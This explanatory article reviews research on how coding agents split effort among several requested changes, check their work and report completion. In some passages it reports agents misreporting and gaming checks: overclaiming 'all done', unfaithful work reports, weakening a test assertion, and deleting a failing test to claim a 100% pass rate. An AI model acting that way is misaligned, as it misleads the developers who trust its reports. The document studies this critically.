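# How coding agents divide effort among requested tasks and check their own work

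## What a coding agent does between a request and its final report

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that reads and edits files and runs commands in a loop until it declares a software task finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent works on its own, then writes a short completion report on what it did and what state the work is in. Many developers read the report instead of following the work, so it matters how the agent divided its effort among the requested tasks and how much of the result it checked before reporting.

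### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions and limits. According to *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), the harness also controls which text reaches the model before each step and whether the run may continue. A run is one attempt at a task, from request to report, and its transcript is the record of every message, command and output.

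Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that Codex runs. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a shell command that lists a folder, or a message for the user. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If it returns a message without a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) finds the same broad design in Claude Code, Codex and a third harness, OpenClaw.

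Anthropic's documentation page *Agent loop* traces a short run for a request to fix the failing tests of a login module. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads the source file and the test file, edits the source, and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its last output contains no tool call, only a one-sentence report that the bug is fixed and the three tests now pass.

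In that run, the agent explored, edited, checked, stopped and reported in that order, but the loop does not enforce the order. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend into one another (gather context, take action, verify results), with the model choosing each step. The basic loop would have ended the same way if the model had skipped the second test run and written the same closing sentence.

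Coding agents differ widely in how much they check their work. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 bug-fixing tasks, using models up to the generation of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The share of steps devoted to validation ranged from 0.1% to 39.3%. Agents that validated more tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.50), although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no validation. Agents that read for longer before their first edit also tended to solve more (0.68). These correlations across 19 agents don't show that careful habits lead to correct fixes, because a better model could well produce both.

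The six agents whose habits were compared across fixes of different sizes hardly adapted to the size of the fix. The strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation whether the fix was small or large, and the weak ones spent 12–19%.

### What ends a run

Every run has some kind of budget. The least familiar is the context window, which is the maximum amount of text the model can process in one call, measured in word fragments called tokens. The harness resends the accumulated history at every step, so a long run fills the window. Most harnesses respond with compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. According to Anthropic, the summary keeps the user's requests but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. If a user asked for ten changes, the summary would probably keep the list but might lose the details of individual changes.

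Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, found that without any such management, 78.7% of runs on a bug-fixing benchmark overflowed a 32,000-token window and ended early, most of them while the agent was still looking for the relevant code. With a 128,000-token window, 8.7% of runs ended this way. With any of the four management methods they tried, none did at any window size.

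Other budgets are simpler. Fan and colleagues allowed 300 steps per task, and their harness also ended a run after eight identical failing commands in a row. The harness in *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) stops when the model makes no further tool call, the turns run out or 30 minutes have passed. Anthropic's developer kit accepts caps on turns and spending, and a run that reaches the turn cap ends with an error code and no final message. So an unwarranted "all done" will usually come from a natural stop, where the agent itself decided to end the run.

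By default, the model decides when to stop. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary request ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more information. The user can interrupt at any point, or set a stopping condition in advance with the /goal command. Each time the agent tries to stop, a second model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't been met. This repeats until the condition holds or the agent reaches a turn limit.

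An agent can stop voluntarily without claiming success. The test environment in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) let agents stop and either flag their work as unverified or escalate to a human, and it recorded both outcomes separately from runs that the harness ended.

Judging whether a fix is complete is hard for a coding agent because the agent cannot see the tests that researchers will later use to grade it, and has to rely on evidence it gathers itself. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) treat producing a correct fix and recognising that it is complete as two distinct abilities.

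### Four things that "done" can mean

Suppose a developer asks an agent for ten changes to a small invoicing program. The agent makes eight of them and doesn't attempt the other two. It tests five of the eight, and all five tests pass. Four of those five changes are correct, but the agent gets the fifth wrong, which was to round the tax on each line of an invoice instead of once on the total. In its final report, the agent writes, "All done, tests pass."

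| Measure | What it asks | Result in the example | Words it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the agent work on the item at all? | 8 of 10 | "All" |
| Correctness | Does the program now do what the user asked? | Between 4 and 7 of 10 | "done" |
| Verification | Did the agent run or inspect the result? | 5 of 10 | "tests pass" |
| Accuracy of the report | Does the transcript bear the statement out? | "All done" is false; "tests pass" is true of five changes | The whole sentence |

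Correctness comes out as a range because nobody has tested the remaining three changes. All three may work, or none.

"All done" is an overclaim, a statement contradicted by the agent's own transcript, which contains no edit for two of the items. "Tests pass" is literally true, but a reader will take it to cover the whole job. It is also an omission, because the report doesn't mention the three untested changes. A researcher with tests for all ten items would also count at least three silent misses, requests that the agent submitted as done although they fail: the two it skipped and the tax rounding.

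An agent can do well on some of the four measures and badly on others. If it makes one change out of ten and reports "I did one of the ten", its coverage is low but its report is accurate. If it makes all ten changes correctly without running anything, it has full coverage and correctness but no verification, and its report is inaccurate only if the agent writes "tests pass". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions.

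A score computed only over attempted items overstates the performance of an agent that skips the hard ones. The invented agent was right on four of the five changes it tested, or 80%, but only four of the ten changes the user wanted, or 40%, are known to be correct.

### What a passing test shows

A test is a short program that runs part of the software and compares the result with an expected one. A pass means that the code gave the expected result on the inputs tested. How well a pass shows that the code does what the user asked depends on who wrote the test and when.

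The project's existing tests predate the request. They are good at catching regressions (behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it), but they usually don't cover features added later.

Agents can write tests that target the new behaviour, but the same model writes both the code and the expected results, so one misreading of the request can end up in both. The tests can also fail to check the new behaviour at all. In the invoicing example, the agent tested its tax rounding on an invoice with a single line, where rounding per line and rounding the total give the same answer, so the test would have passed before the agent changed anything.

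In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how common such checks are. They took the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran while fixing bugs in 110 tasks and reran each one on the original buggy code, the agent's version and the human developer's fix. An informative check fails on the buggy code and passes on the other two. Of the 2,548 passing checks that could be compared this way, 46.0% gave no information about whether the bug was gone, though some of these were still evidence that nothing else had broken.

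Choosing the right tests helps, but it doesn't guarantee a correct fix. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the first passing test in 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. In 52% of the runs, the agent had chosen the file or module that holds the graders' tests (though its copy presumably lacked the new ones), and 28% of the fixes in those runs still failed the grading.

A passing test is also weaker evidence if the agent can edit the test. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a check for the exact value 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another case, after several failed attempts to repair a test, the agent deleted it and reported a 100% pass rate on the rest.

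Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, avoid most of these problems, and researchers use them as their working measure of correctness. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two types by their results on reference code before and after the requested change. Fail-to-pass tests must fail before the change and pass after it, so they check the new behaviour. The single-line tax test would not qualify. Pass-to-pass tests must pass both times, so they catch regressions.

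Even hidden tests only approximate what the user wanted. Wang and colleagues discarded five candidate tasks because the tests required behaviour that wasn't in the specification, so an agent could have failed them without doing anything wrong. A change can also pass every hidden test and still break on an input that none of them covers.

### Why ten good chances make one mediocre one

If each of n requests succeeds with probability p, and the successes are independent of one another, the probability that all of them succeed is

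$$P(\text{all } n \text{ succeed}) = p^{n}.$$

For p = 0.95 and n = 10, this gives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599. The agent gets 9.5 of the ten requests right on average, but about four runs in ten contain at least one failure. It would therefore score about 60% on a benchmark that counts only perfect runs and 95% on one that counts individual requests. With twenty requests, the chance of a perfect run drops to 36%. To have a 95% chance of getting all ten right, the agent would need p of about 0.995, or one failure in 200 requests instead of one in 20.

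This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that steps succeed independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with two steps that each succeed half the time, both decided by the same coin flip. Assuming independence gives a one-in-four chance that both succeed. In fact, they succeed together half the time if both need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

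The same reasoning gives upper and lower limits on how often all ten requests succeed. If the failures always fall in the same runs, all ten succeed 95% of the time. If no two failures ever share a run, the ten 5% risks add up, and all ten succeed 50% of the time. If the failures are independent, the figure is 60%, which is near the lower limit.

Real agents' failures do seem to cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested agents on chains of linked calls to online services rather than on coding. Each segment of a chain also exists as a separate task, so results on single segments and whole chains can be compared. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of segments on their own. If failures were independent, it would pass about 35% of twenty-segment chains, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap is an artefact of grading, which checks the final segment of a chain but only the critical parts of earlier ones. Another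 likely reason is that a model that handles the early segments in a given environment tends to handle the later ones too.

In code, one failure can also cause the next. Wang and colleagues had agents extend a single feature in stages, each building on the agent's own earlier work. Agents passed a stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Some of that difference is probably because harder features lower the pass rate at both stages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that notices an early mistake can still repair it before the run ends.

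The formula also assumes that p stays the same however long the list is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from the same assumption for single steps, then finds that models' accuracy per step does not stay constant over a long task. With a list of requests, an agent keeps its single-request p if it gives each of ten changes the attention it would give to one, but probably not if it divides one request's worth of effort among all ten. A success rate measured on single requests therefore cannot be used in the formula until someone has checked that it holds when the requests arrive together.

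## Many requirements given at once or one at a time

A coding agent may handle a request worse when it is one item on a list than when it is given alone. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada et al., 2025) introduces StyleMBPP, a benchmark that adds up to six style rules to short Python exercises. The ten language models tested satisfied all the rules less often as the number of rules grew. Some of that decline would occur even if the models followed each rule just as reliably, because every extra rule is another chance to fail. The models also wrote each program in a single answer, whereas a coding agent can explore, test and revise.

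A fair test for agents keeps the work the same and changes only how the user assigns it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks based on 34 open-source projects.

### The same task handed over in three ways

Each FeatureLoop task builds towards one goal in two to eight stages, though more than half have only two. One of the longer tasks concerns Excalidraw, a browser-based drawing program. The user first asks for a menu for extending a diagram from a selected shape. The user then asks for a new shape joined to the old one by an arrow, for the arrow to reroute when someone drags either shape, for shapes to change type in place, and finally for blur and clipping effects. Every earlier requirement stays in force.

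In the upfront version, the agent receives the complete specification and has one session to carry it out. In the sequential version, it receives one request at a time and responds to each before the next arrives, all in the same conversation and workspace. The user never mentions whether the earlier work functions. The version with fault reports adds that information. After each response, the researchers run hidden tests, and a fixed model turns up to two of the failures into a complaint worded as a user might write it. The agent can revise its work twice per stage before the next request arrives.

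The starting code, the final requirements and the final tests are identical in all three versions. A run succeeds only if the final code meets every requirement and preserves the project's original behaviour. Twelve models, all running in Claude Code, attempted every task once in each version, for a total of 2,196 runs.

| Model | Everything upfront | One request at a time | One at a time, with fault reports |
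|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37.7% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| Hy4-Preview | 47.5% | 52.5% | 68.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 44.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.1% | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.1% | 49.2% | 60.7% |
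| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 39.3% | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| All models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

All twelve models succeeded more often when given one request at a time than when given everything upfront, by between 5 and 20 percentage points. Results for individual models are noisy, with a margin of roughly 12 points either way, but the pooled gain of 11 points is fairly reliable (95% interval 6 to 19). In 130 of the 732 pairings of a model with a task, only the sequential run succeeded, and in 47 only the upfront run did. The gain varied by kind of software. Success rose from 50% to 83% on seven code library tasks but fell from 12% to 10% on nine TypeScript tasks.

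The agents given requirements one at a time also got more chances to work, so the experiment doesn't establish that a long list of requirements overloads an agent. An agent with six stages gives six responses, and can notice and repair problems in earlier work each time. The average run used 6.9 million tokens upfront, 12.1 million in sequence and 17.8 million with fault reports. For GPT-6 Astra, the average rose from 1.6 million upfront to 8.2 million in sequence. Token counts are a crude measure of effort, since the re-sent history probably inflates them in longer conversations, but the upfront agents still seem to have stopped after much less work.

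Grok 4.6 used only about a fifth more tokens when it received the requirements one at a time than when it received them all upfront, yet its success rate was 10 points higher. That is hard to explain by extra work alone, but the difference comes from nine tasks gained and three lost, which is too few to be reliable. A cleaner design would give the upfront agent the same number of turns, with a bare "carry on" in place of each new request, but Feng and colleagues did not include this comparison.

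Someone who just wants working software may not care much about the cause. Giving the agent the work in pieces produced more complete results but used about 75% more tokens.

### What goes wrong with the missing requirements

Feng and colleagues traced the causes of failure only in the version with fault reports, not in the upfront runs. Of the 732 runs with fault reports, 263 failed. The researchers assigned each failure one main cause, the earliest mistake that explained the outcome.

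Only 13 of the 263 failures happened mainly because the agent never built a behaviour the user had stated. In 70, the agent worked in the right place but got the behaviour wrong, for example by using the wrong order or output format. In 69, its changes left code that no longer built or ran. In 57, it wrote the new logic but didn't connect it to the command, page or service that the user would use. Another 39 happened because parts of the program handled shared data inconsistently. So when a requirement was missing at the end, the agent had usually worked on it, which in the terms of the invoicing example means high coverage but low correctness.

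Better checking might have caught many of these failures. In 198 of the 263 (75%), the agent either didn't test the behaviour along the route a user would take or tested a stand-in for it. One agent wrote a passing test for an internal merging routine, but the live service still used the old code.

Agents also broke features that had already worked. Of the 642 requirements that passed at one stage and were tested again later, 73 (11%) then failed. The rate varied a lot between models. GPT-6 Astra had no failures among its 57 requirements, while Grok 4.6 had 13 among its 46. In one run on the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a fault report, then introduced a crash while working on the second. The crash persisted through the remaining four stages as the agent added profile, launch, status and theme features, and one of the six requirements worked at the end.

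When a request contained information that the agent couldn't have had before, the new behaviour worked after the first response 77% of the time. For 16 requirements that a careful reader of the earlier requests could have predicted, it worked 50% of the time. This comparison overstates the difference, because agents had already built about a quarter of the predictable requirements unasked, and those were presumably the easy ones. The sample of 16 is also small.

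Fault reports rarely led to a complete repair. The first response failed and a report followed at 733 stages, and agents got everything working within two revisions at 113 of them (15%). Only 18 of those repairs took the second revision. The nine TypeScript tasks pull the overall rate down, since they account for 354 of the failed stages but only 14 of the repairs. Without them the rate is 26%, which is still low given that the agents had just read a description of what was broken.

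An agent can also meet only part of a requirement when the work spans several files and it finds only some of them. *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that monitors the training of AI models, where the user wanted each warning to include the measurements behind it. The agent added the new field to the output but didn't change the file that collects the measurements, so the field stayed empty. In a multi-round benchmark, 55% of agents' edits to source files in failed rounds after the first were in files that the human solution had not changed. Not all of those edits were mistakes, since there is often more than one way to build a feature.

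### One request that needs changes in several places

A single request can imply several separate changes without listing them, so the agent has to work out what they are. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real changes of this kind from 41 software ecosystems, which are families of related projects such as the error-tracking tools of the company Sentry. Half are bug fixes and half are new features. Thirteen of the changes require edits in three repositories and the rest in two, where a repository is the folder that holds one project's code and its history. The agent can see all the required repositories and often several others that need no change.

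Wang and colleagues count a task as solved only if every required repository passes its hidden tests. They also sorted the failures by whether the agent had made substantive edits in all the required repositories. Combining the two gives both coverage and correctness:

| Agent | Edited every required repository | Got every one right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 92 of 120 (77%) | 51 (42.5%) |
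| Qwen 3.8 Max in Claude Code | 100 (83%) | 45 (37.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 95 (79%) | 42 (35.0%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code | 94 (78%) | 39 (32.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 86 (72%) | 32 (26.7%) |
| GLM 5.3 in Claude Code | 82 (68%) | 24 (20.0%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Claude Code | 24 (20%) | 13 (10.8%) |

All the agents except Gemini edited every required repository in 68–83% of tasks but got every one right in only 20–43%. Partial success was common. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex fully solved at least one repository in 83% of tasks, nearly twice the rate at which it solved whole tasks. A developer who tested only a solved repository would have thought the whole task was finished.

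Omission is a bigger problem here than in FeatureLoop, probably because the user never names the separate pieces. The repositories agents left out tended to be siblings or partners of the one they fixed. One Sentry task called for the same tracing policy in the Go, Python and Ruby software kits. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex stated that the Go kit was the target, read the Python code for reference, and left the Python and Ruby kits unchanged. In a task on the web tool Swagger, it decided that the underlying library already handled lists correctly and fixed only the user interface. The library then failed all five of its new tests.

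Sometimes the agent recognised a necessary change and didn't make it. In a task involving the game engine Godot, it said the fault was in the Godot code that calls a Sentry component, but it changed only the component. This kind of failure was unusual for GPT-5.6 Sol but made up 56 of Gemini's 107 failures. In most of those 56, Gemini never got past investigating and planning. On a task to compress messages between two programs, it planned the changes to both, made 113 more calls to read or search files, and edited neither program.

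Even in a long run, an agent can distribute its effort badly. On one task, DeepSeek V4 Pro planned early on to change two repositories, but it made 769 model calls and still left one of them untouched.

### Requirements scattered through a long conversation

On a long project, the requirements may be spread across earlier messages, and the client may since have revised or withdrawn some of them. In *Take It from Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark ReqMemBench from 44 real projects to test whether an agent could take over partway through. For 37 client requests from seven of the projects, they gave agents the conversation so far (187 messages on average), the new request and the project files, with 30 minutes to deliver. They then checked whether the project still built, whether the requested change was there, and whether earlier constraints still held.

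Six combinations of model and harness, including GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, together passed all three checks in 11 of 222 attempts, or 5%. The best, GPT-6 Astra, passed in four of its 37. With the conversation cut down to the relevant messages, the total fell from 11 to six.

Wang and colleagues then gave the agents a correct description of the finished project's requirements, so the agents no longer had to reconstruct them. Complete deliveries rose to 18 of 222, or 8%. The researchers conclude that agents struggle to implement a change even when they have the right requirements.

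The details of that condition weaken the conclusion. When agents had the correct requirements, 96% of attempts passed the build check and 91% preserved the earlier constraints, but only 9% made the requested change. The untouched projects pass the build and preservation checks by design, so an agent that changed nothing of importance would pass both checks but fail to make the requested change. Of the 219 submissions, 184 show this pattern, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed it on all 37 targets. In one case, the client wanted a circuit board's battery connector moved to the side opposite the USB port. GPT-5.6 Sol updated the design summary to reflect this but delivered a board file byte-for-byte identical to the original.

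One reason may be that agents in this condition never saw the client's request. They saw only the state the project should end up in, so they had to find the one difference from its current state themselves. An agent that skimmed the list of mostly satisfied requirements could easily have missed that difference.

The 5% figure also probably understates how well these agents do on ordinary software. Fifteen of the 37 targets are circuit boards, Word templates or security reports, and each agent had only one attempt per target. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the unmodified projects fail the test for the new change, but they don't describe a reference solution that passes it, which FeatureLoop and WideSWE both have. Some tests may therefore be harder to pass than the requests suggest.

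A separate exercise, without project files, shows how requirements can get lost during an update. The researchers asked the agents to list the relevant requirements as they stood before a new request and as they should stand after it. Across 312 requests, no agent produced a completely correct updated list, though this strict standard requires every recorded detail to match. When Claude Opus 5.5 handled the request about the battery connector, its "before" list included eight mounting holes of a given size. Its "after" list, in the same response, left out the entire requirement that contained them, although the client had not mentioned the holes.

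### One rule that applies to everything

Some requirements are standing rules for all the code an agent writes. Developers keep them in a configuration file, which the agent reads at the start of a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested a deliberately trivial rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule was to begin every function the agent wrote or changed with the comment "@tracked". Without the file, no agent wrote the comment, so any that appeared came from the rule.

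The odds that the agent would include the comment fell by about 5.6% with each additional function in a session. Odds are the chance that it would include the comment divided by the chance that it wouldn't. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 70% of the time at one point would comply about 57% of the time ten functions later.

McMillan stresses that the decline isn't steady. Much of it came in the first three or four functions, and compliance partly recovered late in long sessions. The recovery seems to come from agents writing pages and layouts last, where compliance was high throughout, and not from renewed attention to the rule. The trend also depends on the task. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when agents built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when they reorganised an existing sidebar, but showed no detectable overall trend when they added a login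 system.

McMillan also did not plan this analysis in advance. The study was designed to test the effects of the configuration file's size and layout, and it found no detectable effects of either. McMillan noticed the decline within sessions while inspecting the data, and patterns found that way are more likely to be flukes than patterns predicted beforehand. The decline also appeared in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The result still needs an independent replication, and the models tested are several releases old.

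### Low effort, misunderstanding or inability

None of these studies can establish why an agent missed a requirement. The agent may have stopped too early, misunderstood what the user wanted, or been unable to do the work, and a failed hidden test looks the same in each case. Some of their comparisons do narrow the possibilities.

The most useful comparison comes from *WideSWE*, which reran 89 of its tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, using the same prompts but a separate run for each repository. In the joint runs, where the agent handled a task's repositories together, it had left 20 of the failed repositories untouched. It got 12 of those right when it worked on them alone, so inability doesn't explain those 12 failures. But a workspace with only one repository also strongly hints that this repository needs changing, so the separate runs may have corrected a misunderstanding about the scope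 of the request rather than a lack of effort.

In one case, the agent does seem to have stopped too soon. A bug affected two libraries of interface components from the MUI project. In the joint run, the agent recognised that both needed changes, repaired one, fixed its test setup and ended the run. In separate runs, the agent fixed both libraries.

By contrast, a separate run fixed only five of the 53 repositories that the agent had edited incorrectly. These failures look more like a limit of ability, or a misreading that the agent makes every time.

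Splitting up the work did not always help either. Separate runs solved 32 of the 89 tasks and joint runs solved 36, although the separate runs used three times as many model calls. The separate runs solved more of the 29 bug fixes (13 against 10) but fewer of the 60 new features (19 against 26). An agent building one half of a feature often needs to see the other half. In a task from the automation tool Ansible, the agent in the separate run had to guess how the other repository stored its data and guessed wrong.

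The "@tracked" rule comes closest to isolating lapses of attention, because any of these models can write a one-line comment, and agents that followed the rule for several functions and then skipped it had evidently understood it. But forgetting a comment is very different from leaving out a feature, and McMillan does not claim that the rate applies to harder instructions.

Some evidence also suggests that agents fail at work within their ability because they look in the wrong part of the code. Liu and colleagues extended the harness to list, before the agent edits anything, which files a new requirement probably concerns and which earlier work it might affect. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in the Terminus-2 harness, the average score per round, where a round scores only if every test passes, rose from 0.163 to 0.371. The same model could evidently complete many rounds that it otherwise failed. The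 added text also included instructions to build and test the work, so the gain may come from directing the agent to the right code, from more checking, or from both.

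## Twenty requests in a row on the same code

FeatureLoop's agents did better when requests came one at a time, but they kept one conversation throughout, and most tasks had only two stages. On a longer project, an early mistake can affect more of the later work, and the agent may not remember the work that introduced it. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this at Amazon with BOBA-Bench, a set of 280 chains from 140 open-source Python projects. In each chain, an agent carries out 20 requests one after another on the same code, without ever being told whether its work was correct.

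*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sends agents a longer series of 100 change requests and counts how many they handle before failing. BOBA-Bench continues after a failure, so it can show how an unnoticed mistake affects later requests.

### From project history to a chain

The requests come from each project's own history. Cuadron and Gupta turned a change into a request if developers had changed the code and its tests together, and if the new tests failed before the change and passed after it. A language model then wrote a specification from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked discussion, without seeing the developers' code. The typical specification is about 500 words long, and the developers' version typically changed 73 lines in three files.

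Each request opens a new conversation that contains only the instructions and the specification. The instructions tell the agent to work only on the current request and not to modify tests, and say that someone will verify the work afterwards. The agent works on the code left from the previous request, can run commands and tests, and submits when it judges the work finished. Hidden tests for every request so far then run in a separate container. The agent never learns the result, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

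Ten models attempted every chain eight times in the mini-swe-agent harness, with unlimited model calls and two hours of command time per chain. Very few chains ran out of time or context, so the models nearly always stopped on their own. Four of the models also ran on a subset of 58 chains in Codex and two other harnesses, and none completed more chains there than in mini-swe-agent.

A model wrote the specifications from tests that the agent can't see, so an agent could fail because a specification left out something the tests require. To guard against this, three models from different families had to agree that each specification gave enough information to pass its tests. No human has reviewed the specifications yet. In trials that started from the developers' code, two models made a total of 16 attempts at each specification and never solved 20% of them. Agents working through the chains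 passed these unsolved specifications only 1–4 percentage points less often than the solved ones, so the unsolved specifications don't explain the main results.

### What the three success rates count

Cuadron and Gupta report that agents complete 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of chains. They also report that agents complete 66–84% of the individual requests within chains, which is a different measure from the share of chains completed.

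The 95% applies when the existing code is sound. Starting from the developers' own code, the ten models passed the next request 93–97% of the time. When they built on their own code, with no earlier failures, they completed 94–97% of requests without a failure.

Within chains, a request counts as complete only if its own tests pass, nothing that worked before has broken, and the agent has repaired any earlier request that was still failing. A single old mistake can therefore count against every later request. Across the 55,545 requests graded in first attempts, the agent left everything working in 73%, introduced a new failure in 9%, and introduced no new failure but left an older one in place in 18%. So the 66–84% range greatly understates how often agents get a new request right.

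The 51% is the share of chains whose final code passes every test, including chains that went wrong earlier and recovered. A stricter score, which requires every request to pass at its own step and nothing to break at any point, averages just under 40%.

| Model | Requests complete within chains | Chains complete at the end | Chains with no failure on the way | Chains in which working behaviour broke |
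|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 22.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.8% | 61.6% | 50.5% | 28.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2% | 53.2% | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73.2% | 51.5% | 38.2% | 40.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0% | 51.2% | 39.8% | 30.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 73.9% | 51.1% | 40.9% | 30.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.8% | 45.2% | 33.3% | 42.2% |
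| Kimi K3 | 68.8% | 44.2% | 33.7% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2% | 39.2% | 27.5% | 42.4% |

Each model's chain completion rate has a margin of error of about six points either way. All the projects are in Python and many are small, with a median of 424 lines of code at the start of their first chain, so the rates may not hold for large codebases. The models had probably seen much of this code in training. Given the first 40% of a code change, Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 reproduced the rest almost word for word in 14–19% of samples. They did not do measurably better on the projects they had memorised, but the margins of error on that comparison are too wide to rule out an effect of 10 points or more.

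### Does a constant failure rate explain the scores?

The formula pⁿ predicts the strict scores well. In chains where nothing had failed yet, agents failed 3–6% of requests, depending on the model. Over 20 requests, a 3% failure rate gives 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% and a 6% rate gives 0.94²⁰ ≈ 29%, close to the observed range of 28–56%. With each model's exact rate, the prediction is 0.6 to 2.9 points above that model's first-attempt score. For Claude Opus 5.5, the predicted score is 56.8% and the actual score is 55.7%.

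This agreement is partly due to how Cuadron and Gupta calculated the failure rate. They used the same chains and counted each one only up to its first failure, so the share of chains that survive all 20 requests is almost by definition the product of the 20 survival rates. The close fit shows that the failure rate stays fairly constant along a chain, but it doesn't show that failures are independent.

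Failures cluster heavily in the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten models completed the same 46 chains, and none of them completed another 44. If the models had failed independently, each group would contain less than one chain on average. Every model also had a higher failure rate in the last five requests than in the first five. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. Such large differences in difficulty between chains would tend to lower the rate over time, because the hard chains fail early and drop out of the count. Later requests may be harder in themselves, or the agent's own accumulated code may make them harder.

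At a constant 95% success rate, the chance of 20 flawless requests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the fall from 95% to 51% also doesn't show by itself that mistakes spread. Actual chain completion is higher than 36% partly because agents repaired some of the damage. Of the 1,697 first-attempt chains that broke at some point, 360 passed everything at the end. Finding out whether a mistake harms later requests requires comparing the same requests on sound and unsound code.

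### Agent-written code and unverified code

An agent working through a chain of requests builds on code that it wrote itself and that nobody has checked. Either condition could cause problems, so Cuadron and Gupta tested the two separately.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. Both versions fulfilled all earlier requests, but the agent had written one (retrying until the hidden tests passed) and the developers had written the other. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code averaged 1 point lower than on the developers' code, ranging from 3.6 points lower to 0.8 points higher. The gap was statistically distinguishable from zero for only three models.

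In an earlier study, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a bigger gap. They deleted functions from real projects, had an agent rewrite them, and then gave the agent another task on either its own version or the original. Success was up to 13.1 points lower on the agent's version, even though both versions passed the existing tests. The largest drop came on a benchmark with long changes across several files. The four models were older and included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

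Newer models may write code that is easier to extend, but some of BOBA-Bench's design choices also make a small gap more likely. The comparison leaves out points in a chain where the agent never got all the earlier requests right. Cuadron and Gupta also removed 14 chains after noticing that a model failed a hidden test on its own code but passed it on the developers' code. They concluded that these tests depended on details of the developers' code that the specifications didn't mention. That is a fair reason to drop the chains, but a real difference between agent and human code would produce much the same test results.

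One experiment isolated the effect of verification by letting a model that had submitted a silent miss continue to the next request as if nothing were wrong. Only failures of the new request's own tests counted. The five models tested failed the next request 4–17% of the time after verified work and 22–30% of the time after a silent miss, an average increase of 18 percentage points.

Part of that increase arises because hard requests tend to follow one another. For three of the models, the researchers also ran the same follow-up requests on the developers' working code. Fable 5 failed 13.1% of them on the working code and 21.8% after its own mistake. GPT-6 Astra failed 13.5% and 28.5%, and Kimi K3 failed 5.6% and 25.0%. The difference is within the margin of error for Fable 5 but not for the other two. An unnoticed mistake seems to make the next request harder, raising the failure rate by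 somewhat less than 18 percentage points on average.

How it does so is less clear. Requests that didn't touch the broken code were no safer. The difference for them was 14–26 points, though with very wide margins of error. They should have been safer if new code fails because it relies on broken code.

Mistakes also tend to persist. Only 27% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, usually one or two requests later. Each additional unrepaired failure was associated with roughly double the odds of failing the next request, although chains with many failures are probably also harder.

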